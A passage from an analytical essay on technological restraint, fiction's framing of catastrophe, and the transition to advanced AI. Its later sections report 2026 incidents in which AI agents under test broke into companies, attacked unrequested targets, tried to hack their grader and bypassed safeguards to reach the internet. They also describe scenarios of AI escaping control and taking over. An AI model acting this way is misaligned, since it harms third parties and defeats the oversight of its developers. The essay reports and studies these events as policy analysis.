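| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Accidents, local protest and political decisions |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards that get blamed for harm but not for delay |

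These estimates are very rough, and the benefits would mostly have gone to the public. A drug company could not have collected the value of every life an earlier vaccine saved. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation, because those who could act might have stood to gain closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion.

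Restraint can sustain itself. When countries build few nuclear plants, engineers learn less about building them cheaply, so the plants stay expensive and fewer people want them. Opponents of geoengineering say that nobody has shown it to be safe, but that evidence would have to come from the experiments they oppose. Restraint can also collapse quickly. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years.

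Restraint can also do harm. Parson cites a projection of about 4,000 deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, and an estimate that pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 people in 2010 alone. A country that gave up nuclear power and burned coal instead probably had more deaths as a result.

It is hard to say how often people resist a dangerous technology, as an invented example shows. Suppose people have built 60 dangerous technologies and abandoned 40. Of the 40, 25 would never have made money and 15 were tempting. Historians know about all 60 that people built but only 10 that they abandoned, 6 of them unprofitable and 4 tempting.

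In this example, a simple count of the known cases gives a restraint rate of 10 in 70, or 14 percent. A careful historian who leaves out the unprofitable technologies gets 4 in 64, or 6 percent, which is further from the true rate among tempting technologies of 15 in 75, or 20 percent. Correcting for unprofitable technologies is the easier task, because the records of known cases can show whether anyone expected to make money, but nobody has a good way to count the tempting technologies that people resisted without leaving a record.

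## How histories and fiction frame technological catastrophe

Most people know about technological disasters from novels, films and popular histories. Their writers choose whose decisions to describe and where to begin and end. Together these choices make a *frame*, a way of telling events that settles in advance who was to blame and whether anyone could have prevented the harm.

### Four frames from fiction

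| Frame | Story | Who is to blame | How they could have avoided the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reckless inventor | *Frankenstein*, a novel by Mary Shelley (1818) | One person | By not building the creature, or by looking after it |
| The revolt of the made | *R.U.R.*, a play by Karel Čapek (1920) | The makers and their customers | By not building workers that could want freedom |
| Creeping dependence | *The Machine Stops*, a story by E. M. Forster (1909) | Nobody in particular | By keeping other ways of living possible |
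| The system nobody controls | *Dr. Strangelove*, a film by Stanley Kubrick (1964) | Whoever designed the system | By changing the design before a crisis |

Victor Frankenstein builds his creature in secret and runs away when it comes to life. Other people reject it too, and it kills his brother, his best friend and his wife. Thomas Midgley, who developed leaded petrol and helped to invent CFCs, can be cast as a real Frankenstein, but only by leaving out the company that paid him and the officials who let it go on selling the fuel. This also means ignoring the difference between lead, a known poison, and CFCs, whose danger nobody understood for more than 40 years. The story fits the atomic bomb even less well, because several physicists thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another, and stopping any one of them would have changed little.

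Čapek's play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot" for artificial workers that a company sells worldwide, until they revolt and kill every human being except one. As the robots surround the factory, the directors argue about who is responsible. A scientist confesses to having made some of the robots more like people, while the commercial director says the company only met demand. Čapek wrote the play about three years after the Russian Revolution, and his robots issue a manifesto much as human revolutionaries did. Someone who expects danger to come as a revolt will look for anger or ambition, and would have missed the dangers of asbestos, lead and CFCs. None of the technologies in the historical cases had goals of its own, so those cases can't show how likely a revolt is.

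In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops*, people live alone in underground rooms, and a worldwide Machine supplies their food, air and conversation. When it begins to fail, they complain about the music and the smell of the bathwater, then get used to both. Eventually it stops and they die. The story describes lock-in well, but it begins when the dependence is already complete. Readers see the harm but little of what earlier generations gained from becoming dependent. When societies came to depend on farming, for example, they gained food for a much larger population. The story's repairers also fail, although in reality people fixed most of the year-2000 computer faults in time.

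The disaster in *Dr. Strangelove* starts when an American general orders a nuclear attack without permission. The Soviet Union has built a machine that will automatically destroy life on Earth if a bomb lands, but has not yet told anyone. Both governments try to stop the bombers, but one gets through. Kubrick leaves out people who successfully override a system, as Stanislav Petrov did in September 1983. Soviet computers indicated that five American missiles were on their way, but Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. He was right, but it would be rash to rely on the officer on duty always making the right judgment.

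### A mistake, a sleepwalk and a timetable

Historians are bound by evidence, but they also frame events. Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race" in the title of a 1987 essay. If he is right that farming damaged people's health, "mistake" is a reasonable verdict on the result, but it also implies that somebody could have chosen better. Diamond's essay gives a reason to doubt this, since he wrote that farmers, who were more numerous, drove out the bands that refused to change.

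In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), the historian Christopher Clark framed the First World War more gently, describing Europe's leaders in 1914 as "watchful but unseeing" and playing down the question of which country was guilty. Fritz Fischer had argued in the 1960s that Germany's leaders knowingly risked a great war. The war was not a technological transition, but machine guns and heavy artillery helped make it terribly destructive, as some people had predicted. Jan Bloch, a Polish banker, argued in 1898 that modern guns would force armies into trenches and that a long war would bring hunger and revolution. In late July 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, warned his government that a war would ruin European civilisation for decades, but within days he was pressing for mobilisation.

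How people frame 1914 affects the lesson they draw from it. If the leaders were unaware of the danger, a louder warning might have saved the peace. But if they saw it and feared what would happen if their rivals mobilised first, they were in something like an assurance game and needed reassurance about one another. Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* describes plenty of calculation and fear in detail, so its title suggests less awareness than its evidence does.

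In a third kind of history, often called *technological determinism*, machines drive events whatever people choose. A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Timetable* (1969) that railway schedules for moving troops turned the crisis of 1914 into a war. In this account, nobody is much to blame, and little could have been avoided once the trains were moving. But on 1 August the Kaiser asked Moltke to send the army only against Russia, and Moltke answered that nobody could improvise such a change. After the war a German railway general, Hermann von Staab, published plans to show that he could have sent four of the seven armies east within about two weeks. He was defending his department's reputation, and the move would have been harder in a crisis than on paper. Still, his plans are evidence that Moltke's refusal was partly a choice.

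Comparing societies that had the same technology helps to test technological determinism. In 1962 the historian Lynn White traced European feudalism to the stirrup, which let an armoured rider fight with a lance. His critics replied that many other peoples had used stirrups without becoming feudal. Competition can severely narrow people's choices, as it did for foragers living beside farmers, but that pressure comes from rivals rather than from the technology itself.

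### What Wells got right

H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) is the best-known case of fiction apparently helping someone foresee a catastrophe. Radium releases an enormous amount of energy, but over thousands of years. In the novel, a scientist named Holsten finds a way to speed this up. A 1914 Scientific American review, *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time*, traced the idea to a 1909 book on radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy.

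| | Wells's novel | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Key discovery | 1933: Holsten makes heavy elements radioactive | 1934: physicists make ordinary elements radioactive. 1938: fission |
| First atomic war | 1956 | 1945 |
| How the bomb works | It has the force of an ordinary explosive but burns on and on | It destroys a city in one explosion |
| Delivery | An airman throws it by hand | An aircraft drops it |
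| Lasting effect | The ground stays uninhabitable | Radioactive fallout, on a much smaller scale in 1945 |
| Political result | A world government takes control | The Baruch Plan fails and an arms race follows |

Wells was right that people would release atomic energy, use it in bombs and drop them from aircraft. The near match between 1933 and 1934 is probably luck, because he had no way to work out the year. In a preface from 1921 he called himself "rather a slow prophet", and noted that the war aeroplane had arrived about twenty years earlier than he had forecast. He was sometimes wrong, as in 1901, when he wrote that he could not imagine a submarine doing anything but suffocating its crew and sinking.

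Leo Szilard, who worked out the chain reaction in 1933, had read Wells's novel. He later explained that he wanted his patent kept secret because he knew from Wells what a chain reaction would mean. Yet according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, he also claimed to have regarded the story as mere fiction. Both statements can be true if the novel showed him the consequences but he took them seriously only once he had a mechanism.

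Even that picture had already appeared outside fiction. In 1904 Soddy told British army engineers that whoever learned to release the energy in atoms could destroy the Earth. AI Impacts doubts that Wells meant the book as a warning, since novelists have many other reasons to write. His success is also weak evidence of how well novelists in general predict technology, because people remember the atomic bombs and forget the death rays that were common in other stories of the period.

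### What two films changed

Researchers have better evidence about *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. *‘Remember! It's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012) reports that about 100 million Americans watched it on 20 November 1983. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze hoped the film would win them support, and conservatives feared it would cause panic, but both were mostly wrong. Although some viewers were very upset, the telephone hotlines set up for them received few calls.

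*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone before and after the film *The Day After* on the same evening. Views on armaments and nuclear war had hardly changed, and President Reagan's standing had improved slightly. Support for a nuclear freeze had little room to grow, since as many as eight in ten people had already backed one in polls in 1982. About as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour a freeze, and a film about the horror of war gave them no reason to change their minds.

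The film *The Day After* seems to have affected feelings more than opinions about policy. For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people reported thinking about nuclear war more and feeling less able to help prevent it, but they were more likely to say they would join antinuclear activities. Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the film's publicity, but other news may have contributed. Within days of the broadcast, American missiles were arriving in West Germany and Soviet negotiators had walked out of arms talks.

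A smaller survey in Knoxville, Tennessee, had mixed results. Miller and Quarles (1984), in *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, interviewed 92 adults before the film and 232 afterwards. Watching it made people more likely to name nuclear issues as a main concern, but not to rate nuclear war as more important when comparing it with crime, inflation and other problems. *Amerika*, a 1987 series about a Soviet occupation of the United States, also changed little. Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987) reported that the share of viewers who thought military spending was too high went from 45 to 42 percent.

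The evidence that the film affected Reagan is much weaker. He watched it at Camp David six weeks before the public did and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed" (Reagan, 1983, *Diary Entry*). Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, credits the film and other events of that autumn with a stark reversal in his policy. But in the same diary entry Reagan concluded that America had to do all it could "to have a deterrent", which was already his policy, and he went ahead with the missiles in Europe.

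Reagan took a more conciliatory tone towards Moscow in January 1984, but by then the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner, its forces had nearly mistaken a NATO exercise for an attack, and Reagan had sat through a briefing on nuclear war plans. Nobody can separate the film's influence from that of these events, and one diary entry saying that it depressed him is weak evidence that it was decisive.

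The evidence that *WarGames* had an influence is stronger, because documents connect the film to a decision. In this 1983 thriller, a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan saw it the day after it opened and asked General John Vessey, his top military adviser, whether such a thing could happen. *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) uses interviews and papers in the Reagan Library to reconstruct what followed. A week later, Vessey reported that the problem was "much worse than you think". Fifteen months of studies led to a presidential directive on computer security.

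Specialists already knew about the danger. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had described it in 1967, and officials had largely ignored him. Because the evidence already existed, the film helped with the second of the four conditions for avoidance, belief among those with power. But the resulting directive put the National Security Agency, a spy agency, in charge of protecting private computers as well as government ones, and Congress soon overrode it.

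People often give *WarGames* credit for American laws against hacking too. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) points out that members of Congress watched clips of it at hearings. But a House committee had already held a hearing on a computer-crime bill in September 1982 (House Judiciary Committee, 1984). Congress was also reacting to real break-ins by a group of young people in Milwaukee. *Attacks on computers*, a summary from Los Alamos, lists the break-ins among the subjects of the 1983 hearings. The film probably sped up legislation that Congress was already considering.

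Writers of fiction can also lead officials astray. New America credits a group led by the science-fiction authors Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle with inspiring Reagan's plan for a space-based shield against Soviet missiles. The government spent billions of dollars on the plan and got very little protection. Fellow writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke thought the shield was technically impossible.

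### Scenarios written as future history

Some forecasters now deliberately write their forecasts as stories. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, narrates the near future month by month as if it had already happened. A fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and has AI far beyond human ability by the end of 2027. In one ending, companies and countries keep racing and the AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, they slow down and keep control.

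The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written a similar scenario in 2021 about the years to 2026. *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed. Scott Alexander, who made that assessment, helped write *AI 2027*, so he was not a neutral judge.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the first year of its own forecast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario.

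| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Its lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65 percent depends on some debatable choices. It is an average across categories, such as revenue and computing power, rather than across individual predictions. A simple average of the 15 predictions gives 75 percent, but seven of them were about computing power, and the forecasters did not want one subject to count for so much. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete was either on schedule (1.04 times the expected pace) or well behind it (0.66 times), depending on how one treats an error in the forecasters' originally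 published graph.

They also judged most of their unmeasured predictions to be on pace, though they admitted that one was already true when they made it. They deserve credit for making predictions specific enough to fail and publishing the failures. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the rise from fully automated coding to superhuman AI would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after they allowed for slower growth in computing and staff.

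The 2025 results don't test either ending. Revenue and test scores mostly followed existing trends, whereas the endings depend on the goals of a much more capable AI and on how governments would respond. Wells similarly guessed the weapon correctly but was wrong about the politics.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI much more capable than people would wipe out humanity. They illustrate this with a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from the company that made it, copies itself in secret and releases an engineered disease, so that the survivors depend on AI for medicine and labour. They say they do not expect events to follow this course. They compare the problem to playing chess against a far stronger opponent, where you can predict who will win but not the moves.

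### Why detail makes a story less probable

A story becomes less probable with every added detail that might be false. The probabilities of the details multiply, as with the four conditions for avoidance, so a whole story can't be more probable than any one part of it. Suppose someone in 1914 had judged Wells's novel this way, looking 50 years ahead. These figures are invented.

| Part of the story | Chance, given the parts above it | Chance of the story so far |
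|---|---|---|
| Scientists release atomic energy | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Somebody builds atomic bombs | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| A country uses them in a war | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Aircraft drop them | 0.9 | 0.108 |
| The survivors set up a world government | 0.1 | 0.011 |

The novel's full story has a chance of about 1 in 90, even though most of its steps are quite likely. The use of atomic bombs in war, however it comes about and whatever follows, has a chance of about 1 in 8. A reader in 1914 who dismissed the novel because of its ending would also have dismissed the prediction that mattered, that atomic bombs would be used in war.

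Readers tend to judge a detailed scenario more likely than a less detailed version of it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the *conjunction fallacy*. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the coming year, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the break would follow. The second group gave higher probabilities, although every case that fits the longer description also fits the shorter one. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to imagine.

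Multiplying probabilities can also mislead, because a danger can look negligible when someone splits one route to it into many steps and ignores the other routes. Suppose a disaster could happen by ten mutually exclusive routes, each with a 2 percent chance. Each route's story is almost certainly false, but the disaster has a 20 percent chance. Yudkowsky and Soares can likewise argue that disaster is likely even if the Sable story is not. Their conclusion then depends on the claim that nearly all routes end in disaster, and telling the story of one route, however vividly, does not support that claim.

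### Are stories any use as evidence?

The main objection to treating stories as evidence is that the author decides how they end. Čapek's robots win because he wrote that ending, and he could have written the opposite one without learning anything new about machines. Authors also prefer events that make good scenes over slow harms, such as children breathing in a little lead every day for years. Yudkowsky complained in a 2007 essay that people discussing AI brought up films such as *The Terminator* as if they were historical cases.

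The best defence of stories is that writing one exposes the unexamined steps in a plan. The screenwriters of *WarGames* needed a way for their hero to reach the military's computer, and worried that it would have no connection to public telephone lines. They asked Willis Ware, who told them that some officers liked to work from home at weekends and left a port open. Trying to make the story plausible led the screenwriters to a real gap in security, though the story did not show that anyone would break in.

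The disaster in *Dr. Strangelove* also results from a missing step, since a machine meant to deter an attack is useless if the enemy has never heard of it. Finding such a flaw does not mean that anyone will fix it. In 1985, two decades after the film, the Soviet Union put into service a system called Perimeter, which could pass on the order to retaliate if its leaders were dead. Unlike Kubrick's machine, Perimeter needed a human crew, but the Soviet government also kept it secret.

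This use of stories works best when readers look for what the author has skipped. In *The World Set Free*, most of the rulers give up their power at a meeting after the war, and the others soon catch the one who hides some bombs. Wells hardly explains why any ruler would disarm before he was sure the others would too. The negotiators of 1946 could not resolve the same problem.

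## What the past cases imply for the transition to advanced AI

The people building advanced AI face the problem that Wells skipped, which is who should hold back first. Several of them admitted this publicly in the second half of 2026. Nobody knows yet whether advanced AI will bring a catastrophic transition, but we can assess how close the world had come by December 2026 to meeting each of the four conditions for avoiding one.

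### From Turing's warning to the incidents of 2026

Some founders of computer science warned about thinking machines before anyone could build one. In a talk in about 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing said that such machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them eventually to take control. In 1960, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that if a machine acts too fast for people to step in, "we had better be quite sure" that it has the purpose we really want. Arthur Samuel, whose program had learned to play draughts, replied that a machine has no will and only carries out its programmers' intentions.

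In 1965 I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Turing, described an "intelligence explosion" in which a machine cleverer than any person could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the first machine cleverer than any person before 2000.

He was wrong about the date, and Turing could not say how anyone would make a machine think. Both were in roughly the position of Leo Szilard in 1934, who had the idea of a bomb but knew of no reaction that would make it work. The historian Henry Adams had even less to go on. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he noticed in 1904 that coal extraction kept doubling, extended the curve to human thought, and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The growth of coal extraction was no reason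 to expect that date, even though it now looks uncanny.

Wiener's warning is more useful because it describes something people can look for, a machine that pursues its goal by means nobody wanted. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The research group METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

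Three other companies disclosed break-ins over the next two months, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

| Disclosed in 2026 | Developer | What its AI did |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Broke into three organisations, as a review of 141,000 test runs revealed |
| 5 August | Meta | Got onto the internet through a wrongly configured test and broke into another company |
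| 18 September | Google | Broke into three companies in May |

Google disclosed its case four months late, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about it, so the list may well be incomplete.

The break-ins were rare and did little damage. If each of Anthropic's three break-ins came from a single run, the rate was 1 in 47,000 runs. But at that rate, a million runs would produce about 21 break-ins, and companies run their agents very often.

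A sceptic can fairly answer that these companies were testing whether their systems could hack, and that the systems did the task they were given but attacked the wrong computers. That explanation works less well for a September incident in which an OpenAI model bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet without permission. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI then delayed training its most powerful models.

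The incidents are therefore good evidence of the kind of failure Wiener described, but much weaker evidence of how large the harm could become. One executive, Amodei, fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but this is a guess.

Some evidence also supports Good's explosion, though most of it comes from the companies themselves. Amodei writes that AI progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic said in October that one of its models had designed better quantum circuits by proposing a design, getting an automatic score and trying again, with no human input between rounds. A system that can do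 this is still some distance from one that can train its own successor. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that some people expect that step as early as the summer of 2027, while others expect it much later. The evidence is more likely to have arrived in time to act on if the later forecasts are right.

### What people accept and what they dispute

In May 2023 many leading researchers signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, treated it as the verdict of the scientists who had developed the technology. Fisher and Severini object that experts disagree about both whether human-level AI would do great harm and whether it will transform society at all. They argue that the second disagreement is mostly about history and philosophy, for instance whether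 past growth in computing will continue, so knowing how today's systems work does not settle it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who signed the statement, has attributed the gap between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and called himself "mildly depressed".

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI now accept more limits on AI development than they did. When people proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones. By September 2026 he wanted the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Neither company accepts that development should stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier,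 Part 2*, an essay published the same day, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first.

The investor Marc Andreessen suspects that executives give such warnings to win rules that shut out smaller rivals. Anthropic had raised about $81 billion on the stock market eleven days before Amodei's second essay, so its reputation was worth a great deal. The essay announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and a warning is better evidence of what a company believes when the company gives something up to act on it. But a delay can also be good advertising. Amodei says that people join Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason.

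Governments' intentions are harder to judge. President Trump vowed in September 2026 never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, but that month his officials agreed to hold talks with China about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In Congress, an updated bill, the FRONTIER Act, added a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, and California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. But Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, because they move so slowly.

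Almost everybody in these disputes thinks AI may become very powerful, and this belief by itself encourages a race. The writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that people would do anything to be first to build superintelligent machines because there was so much to gain. Fisher and Severini think the expectation is partly self-fulfilling. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum had a similar effect on Britain in 1940.

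### Attempts to agree on a slower pace

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,300 people signed it, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The letter asked the US government to help develop the means to slow down automated AI research through international coordination. It didn't say when those means should be used, which made it easier to sign but left the harder decision for later.

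Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to its employees'. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI followed. The second is legally difficult because competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants governments to provide limited exemptions from it.

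On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. Three days earlier, Trump had said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so it may improve safety practices, but it gives a company no assurance that its rivals will slow down.

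That lack of assurance matters to the companies. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, and that its pause in September had a "real competitive cost". This resembles the assurance game, in which holding back was worthwhile only if the other side was more likely than not to do the same.

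More rivals make that harder. Suppose a company has five rivals, and holding back is worthwhile only if all five do the same. If they decide independently, the company has to be 87 percent sure that each will hold back, since 0.87⁵ is about one half. At 80 percent each, the chance that all five hold back is 33 percent. If outside evaluators raised the company's confidence in each rival to 95 percent, that chance would be 77 percent, and holding back would be worthwhile.

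A law could bind every competitor in the country at once, as the Factory Acts did for mill owners. In his second essay, Amodei proposes one with five parts: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on the speed of self-improvement, and powers to stop models that lack adequate safeguards. He wants states to remain free to go further. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes a similar argument from OpenAI, that shared standards would keep cautious companies from losing out.

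American law cannot bind a Chinese laboratory. Trump and Xi Jinping ended a two-day summit in Washington in September without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for a line on which the two countries could report AI incidents (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before leaving for China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover how to test advanced models well and keep human judgment in control. He also wanted neither side to have illusions about their differences (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

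The nearest precedent is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It made misunderstandings less likely but did not limit either country's weapons. The first such limits came nine years later.

Amodei would also keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China while asking it to cooperate on safety. He may be right that the restrictions provide more time. But a Chinese negotiator could object to an agreement that preserves an American lead, much as Henry Wallace objected to the Baruch Plan.

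### Whether the restraint would work

Anthropic put off pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, from November until at least January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for some of the delay. The company also moved staff from improving its models to making them safe. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that it has fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. If so, the risk of a model being stolen or escaping has probably fallen, whatever Anthropic's rivals do.

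Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a new generation takes 120 days to train and training can't start until the wait ends, a 14-day wait adds 12 percent to the cycle and a 90-day wait adds 75 percent. The rule matters more if AI makes training much faster. Even if training took no time, a company could go through at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. The wait therefore limits how fast a company can develop models, though only weakly at 14 days, and the company may keep using its previous model in the meantime.

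A company that sets its own limits can also remove them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is how a player in an assurance game behaves when it stops expecting others to cooperate. The delay in November shows that Anthropic will still give up some time, but six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than it had promised.

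Amodei says his company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find that out or why he would then stop. Mowshowitz also thinks that outside evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies are protecting trade secrets. He adds that a company could write risk reports that satisfy the rules but reveal little.

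Anthropic has set a demanding standard for an international pause. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company as saying that leading laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and each verify that the others had.

Nobody has yet verified limits on AI development, but it may be possible. amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* points to nuclear arms control, where the two sides could limit weapons without trusting each other. The comparison holds in part, because training a leading model takes a huge data centre, which satellites can see much as they could see a missile launcher. But satellites cannot show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers. In that respect, a data centre is more like a vaccine factory that could be making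 biological weapons.

Inspectors who looked more closely might learn enough to copy the model. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, considers ways to prevent this, including chips that would give inspectors a trustworthy record of a computation without revealing its contents. If such chips worked, countries could confirm that a rival had kept its word without learning its secrets, an option the Baruch negotiators did not have.

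Faster AI progress makes any agreement harder to police, because inspectors have less time to catch cheating and each check must be more reliable. Suppose a secret training run would give a decisive lead after six months, and inspectors make an independent check every month. For inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of catching the run in time, each check needs a 39 percent chance of finding it. If the lead takes only three months, each check needs a 63 percent chance, and if it takes one month, the single check needs 95 percent.

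### Is there time to adapt?

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, give the most reassuring account of the transition to advanced AI. They expect AI to be about as important as electricity or the internet, and to spread as slowly. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people then learn to use the products and reorganise their work. This last stage, diffusion, takes longest. Factory owners needed about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because they first had to redesign their factories. In dangerous or heavily regulated work, such as medicine, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread decades after it becomes technically capable. According to a course page from Aalborg University, they conclude that existing institutions are enough to keep people in control.

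Industrialisation is the best-fitting past case, because reformers had time to notice particular harms and propose remedies. But Parliament then took decades to require those remedies, so slow diffusion allows adaptation but doesn't make it likely.

The argument also applies only to harms that depend on people adopting a product. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, which didn't require any customer to change how they worked. And while hospitals may well take decades to change, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, AI laboratories adopt AI within months. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that in four years AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

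*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, argues that gradual effects don't imply that AI is like earlier technologies. It argues that because AI is exceptional, the West must keep control of it and must not hold back its own defences. It does not conclude that anyone should slow down, so people can agree that AI is unlike any earlier technology and still disagree about whether to race.

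### The people who live through it

David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, finds AI worrying even if it is a normal technology, because he thinks farming and industry harmed most of the people they first affected. He offers 2 to 1 odds that even if AI has turned out well by 2040, people will widely agree that it made the world clearly worse for a time.

To widen the evidence, Manheim asked a chatbot for the five largest technological transformations, and it listed farming, writing, iron, fossil fuels, and electricity with computing. He then asked for a plausible case that each had at first harmed most of the people it affected, which he admits was a leading question. He names exceptions, including vaccines, sanitation and infection control, which helped people from the start.

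So few cases give only a rough base rate. One simple method, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance that the next case will be harmful when *s* of the *n* cases so far were harmful:

P = (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

Farming and industry alone give 3 ÷ 4, or 75 percent. Counting all five transformations as harmful gives 86 percent, and adding the three exceptions lowers that to 60 percent. The estimate depends more on which cases are included than on anything people know about AI.

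Manheim's explanation of the pattern is more helpful than the count: technologies such as vaccines improve people's lives directly, while those that change production or organisation tend to strengthen whoever is already powerful. Everyone else may wait a long time for a share of the benefits. AI could have both effects, by finding new medicines and replacing workers, so the pattern is not enough to predict which will come first.

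He also wonders whether the bad period is getting shorter with each transition. He estimates that it lasted about 10,000 years for farming and 100 years for industry. Dividing by a hundred again would give one year for AI, but any two points fit a line, so this is barely a forecast. A short bad period could still be severe, and a legislature as slow as the one that left Manchester without sewers would not act before a one-year crisis ended.

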